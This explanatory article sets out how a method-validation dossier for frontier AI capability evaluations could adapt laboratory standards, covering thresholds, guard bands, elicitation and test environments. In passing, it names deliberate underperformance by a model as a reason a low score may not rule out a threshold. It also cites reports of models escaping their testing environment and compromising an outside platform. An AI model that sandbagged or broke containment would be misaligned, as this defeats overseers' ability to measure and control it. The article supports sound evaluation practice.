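# Contents of a method validation dossier for a frontier AI capability evaluation

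## What method validation is and what its records contain

A method validation dossier is a file of evidence that a laboratory's test method is fit for a stated use. Laboratories that analyse water, food or blood routinely keep such files, and auditors inspect them. The same kind of file could support the tests that developers and governments run on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

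### Capability evaluations and the decisions they inform

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or repeating a published experiment, and reports how often it succeeds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates these tests from impact evaluations, which measure a system's effects once people are using it. Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations considering a system use them to see whether it can take over particular work.

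For a frontier developer, the decision often depends on whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability at which a policy or law requires something different, such as stronger safeguards or a restricted release. A score that is too low can lead to the release of a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards, and one that is too high can keep a harmless model from being released. Governments may also come to attach powers to this kind of finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that the developer Anthropic put to the US Congress. The bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, for instance from an AI-enabled biological weapon, that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

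### The laboratory standard and its definition of validation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue it jointly. The 2017 edition, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to any organisation that tests, calibrates or takes samples for testing, whatever its size, and is not limited to chemistry. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) attests to a Colorado company's competence in biometrics testing only.

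The standard defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and validation as verification in which those requirements are also adequate for an intended use. ISO/IEC's example is a procedure for measuring the concentration of nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum.

Suppose a laboratory has measured nitrogen in river water for years and a hospital asks it to measure nitrogen in serum. Serum contains a lot of protein, which contains nitrogen, so the chemist must first establish which nitrogen the hospital wants measured. She then records the range of concentrations the method must cover and the uncertainty the hospital can tolerate. She adds known amounts of nitrogen to serum samples, checks how much the procedure recovers, and repeats the measurements over several days. Using the same instrument and having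 flawless records for water would not show that the serum results are right.

An AI test that is valid for one claim may not be valid for another, just as a chemical method that works on water may not work on serum. For example, a test that ranks coding assistants well enough for a purchasing decision may be useless for concluding that a model cannot do research on its own.

### Why a frontier test would count as laboratory-developed

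Clause 7.2.2 of the standard requires a laboratory to validate non-standard methods, methods it developed itself, and standard methods that it has modified or uses outside their intended scope. The *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019) from OLAS, Luxembourg's accreditation body, quote the clause and conclude that a laboratory using a standard method unchanged only has to confirm that it can apply the method correctly.

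Much therefore depends on what "standard" means, and accreditation bodies do not all define it the same way. European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods* considers a carmaker that writes its own test and obliges outside laboratories to use it. It defines a standard strictly, as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, which should be public and indicate the method's performance. OLAS is less strict. It leaves the decision to the technical auditor and accepts that publication in a scientific journal can give a method the status of a reference. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) calls for validation of any method taken from the scientific literature, with or without published performance data.

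Frontier capability tests generally fall well short of the European criterion. Evaluators write many of the tasks themselves and keep some private so that the answers don't leak into training data. The bodies that might approve a common procedure hardly exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues call the standards-setting organisations around independent AI evaluation "nascent".

An evaluator that uses a public benchmark usually still has to validate its method, because the shared tasks are only part of it. In laboratory usage, a method is the whole written procedure. For an AI test, that also includes the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns), the time and computing budgets, the number of runs, the grader (the person, program or model that marks each output) and the statistical analysis. Evaluators choose most of these themselves. Two laboratories that run identical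 tasks through different scaffolds are using different methods, and each would need its own validation, even if an auditor accepted the task set as a standard. An evaluator could avoid validation only by exactly following a recognised procedure whose performance somebody had already measured.

### How much validation, and by what means

The clause requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary to meet the needs of the given application" but sets no number of experiments, so the laboratory has to justify where it stops. For chemists, Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2025) gives general guidance on method validation, and its supplement, *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (Barwick, 2025), lists what the laboratory should consider when deciding how much to do: regulatory requirements, the status of the method, the laboratory's experience with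 similar methods, the scope, and how critical the decisions based on the results are. The laboratory then asks what could go wrong if its plan covers too few kinds of sample or too few repeats.

By that reasoning, a test engineers use to track weekly progress needs far less validation than one that decides a release. OLAS also accepts cost and time as reasons to take fewer measurements, provided the laboratory justifies the reduction and accounts for it in its calculations. An evaluator that can afford only five runs per task may stop at five if its stated uncertainty reflects that.

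Time is harder to negotiate. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers demand very short turnarounds from outside evaluators. A laboratory facing such a deadline would have to validate its method on earlier models before the new one arrives.

A note to the clause lists six techniques, which a laboratory may use alone or together. The AI testing counterparts in the right-hand column are suggestions and do not come from the standard.

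| Technique in the note to clause 7.2.2 | Possible counterpart in a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Evaluating bias and precision with reference standards or materials | Giving the grader outputs already known to be right or wrong; repeating runs on a stored model |
| Assessing systematically the factors that influence the result | Finding out how far the scaffold, the grader and the choice of tasks each move the score |
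| Testing robustness by varying controlled parameters | Making small changes to the wording of prompts or to the time limit |
| Comparing results with those of other validated methods | Running a second validated test of the same capability, if one exists |
| Comparing results between laboratories | Having two evaluators run the same written procedure on the same model |
| Evaluating uncertainty from theory and practical experience | Modelling statistically how scores vary across tasks and runs |

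The laboratory pattern fits worst for reference materials. To demonstrate accuracy, the Standards Council of Canada requires a comparison with an independent known reference. A chemist can often buy a certified material for this, but an evaluator cannot buy a model with a certified ability to do research. Some chemical methods have a related difficulty because the procedure itself defines the quantity being measured. Barwick notes that comparison with a separate reference method does not apply in such cases. A model's success rate on a given set of tasks, with a given scaffold and budget, is also defined by the procedure that measures it. An evaluator can therefore measure that rate accurately and still be wrong about the wider capability that the threshold refers to, so the inference from one to the other needs separate evidence.

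### The five records

An online copy of the clause, *7.2.2 Validation of Methods*, sets out five records that the laboratory must keep:

1. the validation procedure it used;
2. the specification of the requirements;
3. the determination of the method's performance characteristics;
4. the results it obtained;
5. a statement on the validity of the method, detailing its fitness for the intended use.

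The validation procedure, which is easily confused with the method itself, is the laboratory's plan of experiments for examining the method. Barwick says the laboratory should finish developing the method first, validate only the final version, and get the plan approved before any experimental work begins. For an AI evaluator, that means adjusting prompts and tools during development and then freezing them. If engineers keep improving the scaffold during the validation runs, the records will describe an outdated version of the method.

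Requirements specify how well the method has to perform. A laboratory can take its target values from a regulation, from a similar procedure already known to be fit for purpose, or from the current state of the art, which Barwick describes as what the method is capable of. The first two mostly don't exist for AI evaluations, so evaluators will be tempted to use the third. That is nearly circular, because a method can hardly fail to meet a target set by its own best performance. Evaluators can avoid this problem by basing the target on how large an error would change the decision the evaluation informs.

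Performance characteristics are measured properties of the method, such as its repeatability (how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions), its bias and its working range. The record of their determination shows how the laboratory measured each one, and the results give the values. The Standards Council of Canada also wants the raw data available for review, along with a description of the method, estimates of uncertainty and a competent person's authorisation. OLAS asks for an analysis of the critical points in the process and an account of how the laboratory will keep monitoring the method. Both require a conclusion, and measurements without a decision on fitness for purpose do not meet the clause.

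### Validation, verification, monitoring and reporting

Laboratories use similar names for four different activities, and AI evaluators do versions of all four. The hospital's serum measurements illustrate the differences.

Validation establishes that the procedure is good enough for serum and for the hospital's purpose. A second laboratory that adopts the procedure unchanged then verifies it, which means checking that its own staff and instruments can reach the performance already on record. (The standard defines verification more broadly and counts validation as one kind of it.) INAB, the Irish accreditation body, expects a verification record to justify the choice of method, review the existing validation, determine performance on the relevant sample types and state the competence of the staff. For quantitative tests, OLAS requires both validation and verification to cover repeatability,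 trueness and measurement uncertainty. Validation must also cover detection limit, specificity and robustness, which a laboratory verifying a standard method examines only if appropriate.

Monitoring begins once the method is in use. Under clause 7.7 (*Ensuring the Validity of Results* in an online copy), the laboratory retests retained samples, runs control materials, tries blind samples and compares itself with other laboratories, and it records the data so that trends are visible. For an AI evaluator, the retained sample could be a reference model that is stored unchanged and retested every few months. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the method has changed. This monitoring detects drift, but it cannot show that the method was suitable in the first place, since a test of the wrong capability can return the same score for years.

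A report under clause 7.8 concerns a single result. According to NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk*, a test report identifies the method and the item tested, gives the results, names whoever authorised it, and states that the results relate only to the items measured. Kalkar and colleagues want AI findings to be similarly restricted, each to a specific version of a system and to stated uses and conditions. The report doesn't have to contain the method's validation, so a reader who wants to know whether the score deserves trust has to consult the validation file.

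### The example test and the parts of the dossier

A validation dossier for a frontier capability evaluation is a proposal that adapts the five records of clause 7.2.2 to AI models. As of October 2026, no evaluator appears to have published one, though some may hold one privately. The standard requires laboratories only to retain their records, not to publish them. The institutions that might ask for a dossier are also unfinished. Kalkar and colleagues list mechanisms for establishing method validity among the supports that independent evaluation needs but does not yet fully have.

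An invented case, called the example test, shows what the dossier would have to do. A laboratory wants to know whether a model can carry out software research without human help. It gives the model 100 reporting tasks, which are tasks that count towards the published score, and runs each one five times. The model succeeds in 210 of the 500 runs, a success rate of 0.42. The policy sets the threshold at 0.50, so the model seems to fall below it, and the developer seems free to release the model with ordinary safeguards.

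To justify that conclusion, the laboratory needs evidence about the method as well as the score. Another 500 runs might give a score of 0.47. The grader might reject correct work. The tasks might resemble programming exercises more than research, or the same model might score above 0.50 with better tools. The dossier would hold the evidence on each of these points, in the following order.

| Part of the dossier | What it holds | Corresponding record in clause 7.2.2 |
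|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and requirements | The claim and the decision, the models covered, the capability to measure, the threshold, the acceptance criteria | Specification of the requirements |
| 2. Method | Tasks, scaffold, budgets, runs, grading, analysis, and the protocol for elicitation (getting the model to show the capability it has) | None of the five; the Standards Council of Canada asks for it |
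| 3. Validation plan | The experiments, the models to run them on, the repeats and the calculations, all approved in advance | Validation procedure |
| 4. Precision and uncertainty | How far scores vary on repetition, and the uncertainty of a reported score | Performance characteristics; results |
| 5. Bias, interference, range and robustness | Errors in one direction, irrelevant influences on the score, the span of capability the test can measure, sensitivity to small changes | Performance characteristics; results |
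| 6. Limitations | Conditions and claims that the evidence does not cover | An addition, in support of the statement of validity |
| 7. Statement of validity | A signed conclusion on fitness for the intended use | Statement on validity |
| 8. Conditions for revalidation | Changes that oblige the laboratory to test the method again | An addition, based on the clause's rule about changed methods |

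The requirements come first because the laboratory has to set them before it sees any scores. Once the invented laboratory knows its model scored 0.42, it can always find an acceptance criterion that the method meets.

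## Stating the intended use, the threshold and the acceptance criteria

The first part of the dossier states what the laboratory wants to conclude from a score and how well the method must perform before anyone may draw that conclusion.

### The claim and the decision

Using a score to justify a release takes two inferences, one from the score to a claim about the model and another from that claim to a decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the same gap between score and decision in a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but retention also depends on working conditions, so its accuracy justifies neither the judgement of character nor the rejection. The dossier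 should therefore state the observation, the claim and the decision. In the example test, the observation is that the model succeeded in 42% of runs, the claim is that it cannot yet do software research without human help, and the decision is that ordinary safeguards are enough.

Drug development has a usable template. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) calls for a context-of-use statement for each AI agent, naming its users, setting, permitted data sources, the decisions it influences, the actions it may not take and the assumptions about human oversight. Most of these fields carry over to a capability evaluation. Permitted data sources become the tools and network access the model gets during the test, and prohibited actions become uses of the score that the laboratory excludes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*,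 guidance from nine countries and the European Union, also has evaluators settle their purpose before they choose any benchmark. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released for comment in January 2026, likewise begins with the evaluation's purpose.

The statement of intended use should specify how much weight the score carries. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, automated scores inform a judgement based on all the available evidence, and an internal advisory group can ask for deeper investigation before that judgement is made. More false alarms are acceptable if a score only triggers further investigation than if it alone determines whether a model is released.

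This section should also state the access conditions, because they can change whether a model's score crosses the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra, the company's most capable released model, scored 63.33%. It had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. Counting them as correct makes sense if the claim concerns what a determined attacker could extract, but much less sense if it concerns the help an ordinary customer gets. The laboratory has to choose one convention before the run, or test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Under its framework, OpenAI prefers to test such a version, and adds further training if it plans to release the model's weights.

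Finally, the statement should specify what happens if the evidence fails to support the claim. Mukundan and colleagues list four options: narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider decisions that relied on it.

### The construct and its sub-skills

The construct is the capability the test is meant to measure. Its definition has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether a given task belongs in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to state the construct's scope and exclusions, and to measure sub-components separately where they could confound the result.

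OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement split a broad capability into narrower tasks. Astra had to find bugs in 41 real research experiments, write efficient low-level code for the company's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, plan the further training of an existing model and compete in machine-learning contests. Each test supplies the objective, so a high score would not show that a model can choose a research question worth pursuing. OpenAI also cautions that success with the small language model does not show that a model can run training at frontier scale.

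An average score can hide large differences between sub-skills. Suppose the example test gave a quarter of its tasks to each of four sub-skills, and the model scored 0.80 on coding, 0.60 on running experiments, 0.20 on designing them and 0.08 on interpreting the results. Its mean would be 0.42, the same as that of a model that scored 0.42 on all four, but the second model might be much closer to working alone. If every sub-skill is indispensable, the low score for interpretation is better evidence than the mean that the model lacks the capability. Automatic grading adds another bias, because evaluators drift towards skills that a program can mark, and a program can check whether code runs far more easily than whether a conclusion follows from the data.

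For the example test, the entries might read as follows.

| Entry | Example test (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's ability to do software research without human help is below the policy's threshold |
| Decision | Ordinary safeguards if the laboratory rules the threshold out; stronger safeguards or more testing if it does not |
| Weight of the score | Required for the decision, alongside other evidence |
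| Models | Language models that can operate a command line, in the exact version proposed for release |
| Access | A variant with negligible refusals; the tools and budgets in the written method; no release of weights |
| Construct | Taking a written software research question to a defensible result with no human intervention |
| Sub-skills | Designing experiments, writing and debugging code, running experiments within a budget, interpreting results |
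| Outside the construct | Choosing the question; work in physical laboratories; training at frontier scale |
| Excluded uses | Ranking developers; forecasting; claims about cyber or biological capability |
| Threshold | A success rate of 0.50 |

### Why four uses need different performance

An evaluator who wants to rank models needs a test that separates them. Errors that affect all the models equally matter little. If a grader wrongly rejects one in twenty correct answers from each of two models, their ranking usually stays the same. A test on which both models score near the maximum is useless for ranking them, however accurate it is.

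Tracking a trend depends on the method staying the same for months or years. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's scores on one capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it. It had also changed the scoring of another cyber test, ExploitBench, which raised results slightly. Plotting a trend across a scoring change requires rescoring the older models.

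To conclude that a model has reached a threshold, the evaluator mainly has to exclude false successes. A poor scaffold doesn't undermine this conclusion, since a model that succeeds despite it has the ability, but memorised vulnerabilities can. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

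Ruling out a threshold is the hardest of the four, and it is the purpose of the example test. The laboratory has to show that failures reflect a lack of ability rather than a small budget, a poor prompt, unrepresentative tasks or deliberate underperformance by the model. OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capability as a lower bound. A bound above the threshold shows that the model exceeds it, but a bound below the threshold leaves open how much better the model could do. A rule-out therefore needs separate evidence on the elicitation shortfall, the amount by which the score understates what the model could do with better elicitation.

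### Turning a threshold in words into a score

Developers mostly describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI links these descriptions to tests through "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability level. For a set of 322 virology questions, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate of the 80th percentile of human experts. It based this on results from 36 experts, whose mean score was 22.1% and whose 78th percentile was 30.8%. Astra scored 55.78%, above the threshold.

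The capability level behind that mark is the ability to help a novice create a known biological threat. Such help is more plausible from a model that beats most experts on written questions, but the novice still has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI had no human baseline for newer tests. For a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it set a mark of 0.60 on the R² scale, where 1 is perfect prediction. It did so after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes setting the mark as difficult. Astra scored 0.40, below the mark. Nobody has observed how much predictive skill a model needs before it starts to make novel pathogens feasible, so the experts were giving informed guesses, and a dossier should label them as such.

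#### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

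On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It then tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the level.

Because of the doubts about ExploitBench, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra gained control of the target far more often than its predecessor. Experts then had Astra attack two real products, a browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It broke into the kernel in less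 than 12 hours.

The weakest step is generalizing from those two products to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". Irregular, an outside security company, had Astra attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges. The model solved 86, including some with previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's conclusion is still defensible for its purpose, because the decision was to add safeguards and an error would have meant unnecessary delay. The same evidence would only weakly support a claim that Astra can break into most critical systems.

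#### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of AI progress, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that the doubling could refer to either the aggregate capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it meant aggregate capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

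This reading is much further from any test score. An evaluator would have to argue from success on research tasks to time saved in a real laboratory, from there to a faster research programme, and from that to faster progress in capabilities. A simple formula shows how much can get lost on the way. If AI takes over a share *p* of the time a research programme needs and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by

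1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the AI takes over half of the programme's working time (*p* = 0.50) and works ten times as fast as people, the programme runs 1.8 times as fast. Even an instantaneous AI would only double its speed. A success rate of 0.50 on test tasks does not mean that *p* is 0.50, because the tasks may cover only the quick parts of the job, checking failed attempts takes time, and experiments may have to wait for computing capacity. Inferring the speed of the whole programme from task success is therefore the weakest step, and adding similar tasks would not strengthen it. Measuring how long real projects take with and without the model might.

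Anthropic had a similar problem with an earlier research threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was increasingly difficult to establish and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

The example test avoids this translation only because its invented policy gives the threshold as a success rate. The dossier would still have to record who chose 0.50 and why.

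### Decision rules and guard bands

Once the threshold is a number, the laboratory needs a decision rule, which states how it will account for uncertainty when comparing a result with the threshold. JCGM 106, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, sets out the theory. ILAC-G8, *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, gives practical advice on applying it.

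The easiest rule, simple acceptance, compares the result directly with the limit, but an item exactly on the limit then passes half the time. For more protection, a laboratory can keep a guard band, which is a margin between the limit and the results it will accept. ILAC-G8 describes a common choice of about two standard uncertainties (a standard uncertainty is the uncertainty of the result expressed as a standard deviation). This limits the chance of wrongly passing an item to roughly 2.5%. ILAC-G8 also allows more than two verdicts, so a result close to the limit need not count as a clear pass or a clear fail.

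In the example test, the laboratory rules the threshold out only if the one-sided 95% upper limit of the score is below 0.50. If errors follow a normal distribution, that limit lies 1.645 standard uncertainties above the score. At the largest uncertainty the laboratory permits, 0.06, the guard band is

1.645 × 0.06 = 0.099,

so only a score below 0.401 rules the threshold out. The next table gives the chance that a model gets cleared at that uncertainty, assuming the score has no bias.

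| Model's true success rate | Cleared with the guard band | Cleared by simple acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.42 | 38% | 91% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.55 | under 1% | 20% |

The observed score of 0.42 would have a lower limit of 0.321 and an upper limit of 0.519, so it would neither rule the threshold out nor rule it in. For a score of 0.42 to rule the threshold out, the combined uncertainty would have to be below about 0.049, and whether the method achieves that depends on the precision measurements. The decision rule has to cover inconclusive results like this one. One option is to follow OpenAI's response to Astra in August, which was to tighten controls as soon as a threshold could not be ruled out, and to continue testing.

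#### Unequal costs of error

The guard band makes missed dangers rarer but false alarms more common. With a true rate of 0.42, the model in the table is below the threshold, yet it fails to be cleared 62% of the time. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how bad each error is. If a missed danger causes a loss *M* and a false alarm causes a loss *F*, clearing the model is worthwhile only when the probability that it has reached the threshold is below *F*/(*F* + *M*). A 5% limit therefore means judging a missed danger to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed danger is judged 99 times as bad, the limit becomes 1%, the guard band grows to 0.140 and the score has to be below 0.360.

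This calculation treats the 95% limit as a probability about the model, which is reasonable only if the laboratory has no other relevant information. If the developer's previous model scored 0.48, the new one is probably no weaker, and a score of 0.39 is somewhat suspect. JCGM 106 allows for such prior knowledge, and a dossier could include it if the laboratory records it before testing.

Developers already lean towards caution. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical, in cybersecurity. But false alarms also do harm. OpenAI expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and some of the people affected do legitimate defensive security work. An evaluator who sets the error rates is weighing these people's interests against those of potential attack victims. Whoever is accountable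 for the policy should therefore make that choice, and the laboratory should record who made it.

Better measurement eases the trade-off. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, lists a reduced need for large safety margins among the benefits of better metrology for AI. If the example laboratory halved its uncertainty to 0.03, the guard band would shrink to 0.049, and a score of 0.42 would rule out the threshold at the same 5% risk.

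### Acceptance criteria and their preregistration

A guard band covers only the errors that the laboratory has included in its uncertainty. Acceptance criteria, the minimum performance that a method must reach before anyone uses it for the decision, have to deal with the rest. The example test has three:

- a combined standard uncertainty of at most 0.06;
- a gain of at most 0.02 from the last doubling of the token budget, the amount of text the model may process and produce;
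- a grader checked on at least 100 outputs that people have marked.

The figure of 0.06 follows from the decision. Suppose the policy's owner accepts a 5% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of exactly 0.50, and wants to clear a model with a true rate of 0.30 95% of the time. The difference of 0.20 between the two rates must then cover 1.645 standard uncertainties on each side of the cut-off, or 3.29 in all, so the standard uncertainty can be at most 0.20/3.29, or 0.061. A laboratory willing to clear only much weaker models could accept a larger uncertainty and use fewer tasks.

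The budget criterion guards against a score that is low because the model's budget was too small, but it cannot show that the score has stopped rising. For example, the last doubling of the budget might add 0.02 and bring the score to 0.42. If each further doubling added half as much as the one before, the score would never exceed 0.44. If each added the full 0.02, four more doublings, or sixteen times the budget, would raise it to 0.50. A laboratory should therefore plot the gains from several doublings and state which pattern they resemble. It should also state whether the 0.02 limit applies to the observed gain or to the upper end of its uncertainty range, since random variation could hide a real improvement.

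The third criterion follows the International Network's advice to validate automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. Public graders can need this check too. OpenAI found that the grader supplied with a benchmark for discovering software flaws could not trace causes accurately, which capped the scores, and it added a second agent to the grading. Even if the grader and the human markers agree on all 100 outputs checked, the grader's true error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, and with five disagreements it could be about 10%. A grader that rejected one correct output in ten, and made no other errors, would turn a true success rate of 0.47 into 0.42. The criterion specifies how many outputs to check but sets no maximum error rate, so the laboratory has to correct the score for the errors it finds or include them in the uncertainty.

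To prove that the criteria were set before the first scored run, the laboratory can sign and date them and deposit a copy with someone outside the evaluation team. Researchers in medicine and psychology call this preregistration. The laboratory can still change the criteria later, but the file should keep the old version and the reason for the change.

Astra's biology results show why the reasons for retiring a test matter. The model exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of the four tests for the High level, and the company is considering retiring two of those three because models may have saturated them. Saturation is a sound reason to drop a test used to rank models, but a test that guards a threshold exists to detect when a model passes the mark. If such a test is dropped after a model passes it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the laboratory was doing routine maintenance or removing an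 inconvenient result. The example laboratory could avoid this suspicion by listing in advance its grounds for retiring a test and, if it changes a criterion after a score is known, by applying the new criterion only to the next model.

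## Describing the method and the elicitation protocol

The second part of the dossier describes the exact procedure that the acceptance criteria apply to. It has to cover elicitation as well as tasks and grading, because changing the prompts, tools or budgets changes the method.

### What a second team needs to know

A laboratory can check its description of the method by giving it to people who had no part in the work. If they can run the test without asking questions, and their score differs from the laboratory's only by chance, the description is probably complete. They would need at least the following information.

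| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version or checkpoint, and its relation to the version proposed for release |
| Serving route | Provider, interface, context length, numerical precision if known |
| Safeguards | On or off; any variant trained to refuse less; any attempt to bypass them |
| Tasks | Version of the task set, and which tasks belong to which split |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, handling of long histories, feedback given during a run |
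| Generation settings | Temperature and other sampling settings; reasoning effort |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, turns and time, and what counts towards each |
| Runs | Number per task, and the rule for repeating a run that crashed |
| Scoring | Grader and its version, the submission that counts, how runs are combined |
| Code | The commit, an identifier for the exact state of the software |
| Environment | Network boundary, credentials, monitoring, who can stop a run |

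A model's name is rarely enough to identify it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used the newer of two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested. That checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Readers of a report that named only "Mythos Preview" could not tell which checkpoint it meant.

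The serving route matters for a similar reason. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can materially change its abilities. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores. Private tasks have no published scores, so the laboratory would first have to run a public benchmark through the same route. The Network also notes that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests.

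McFadyen and colleagues' protocol shows the level of detail required. Each model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, separate from the run's total budget. Once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A second model ended the run if it judged three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. The researchers repeated any run in which a single call exceeded 90 minutes. Someone who knew only the scaffold's name and the total budget would have to guess these four rules and would probably get a different score.

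#### Which submission counts

The scoring rule needs particular care. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback on correctness, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points when they told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't.

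Feedback on correctness is realistic when a program can check the work, for example by running code. In the example test, nobody would tell the model that its interpretation of an experiment was wrong. Since the claim concerns research without human help, the laboratory should score the final submission and give the model no feedback on correctness.

How the laboratory combines runs matters just as much. The invented model succeeded in 210 of 500 runs, with five runs on each of 100 tasks. It might have solved 42 tasks five times each, or every task at least once. A rule that credits any success in five attempts would report 0.42 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, while the mean is 0.42 in both. Crediting any success suits a claim about an attacker who can recognise a working exploit and discard the failures. A claim about the model working alone needs the mean, unless the model can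 pick out its best attempt.

### The test environment

The environment section should specify which machines and addresses the model can reach, what credentials it holds, what the laboratory logs and who can halt a run. Poor containment can harm outside systems as well as the quality of the score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* cites reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in 2026 and compromised the Hugging Face platform. Before any model runs, the laboratory can test the boundary by trying to reach addresses that should be blocked from inside the environment, and file the result in the dossier.

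METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well models work autonomously, lists accidentally restrictive sandboxes among the infrastructure bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Its other examples include wrong token limits, services that block automated visitors, and software libraries that are no longer available.

The International Network recommends disabling internet access unless it is essential, partly because models look up answers, which can bias the results. Software research requires code libraries and published papers, so the example laboratory could provide local copies of both, frozen on a stated date. The model could then work without internet access, and another team could repeat the test after the originals had changed.

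### Exploratory, tuning and reporting tasks

Elicitation is a series of experiments, and a laboratory that experiments on the tasks it later reports will overstate what it has achieved. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no tasks in common:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does;
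- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final run only.

The Network presents these percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. The example test has 5 exploratory tasks, 100 tuning tasks and 100 reporting tasks. Under the rule of thumb, the 205 tasks would divide into roughly 150 for tuning and 50 for reporting. That would help the laboratory choose its settings, but halving the number of reporting tasks would make the uncertainty in the published score from the choice of tasks about 1.4 times as large. A laboratory that has to compare its score with a threshold has good reason to prefer the even split.

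The evaluation team should also decide how to allocate tasks to the sets. Drawing tasks at random within each sub-skill keeps the mix of sub-skills similar in both large sets. Tasks that share a codebase or dataset belong in the same set, since a prompt tuned on one task may contain hints about another.

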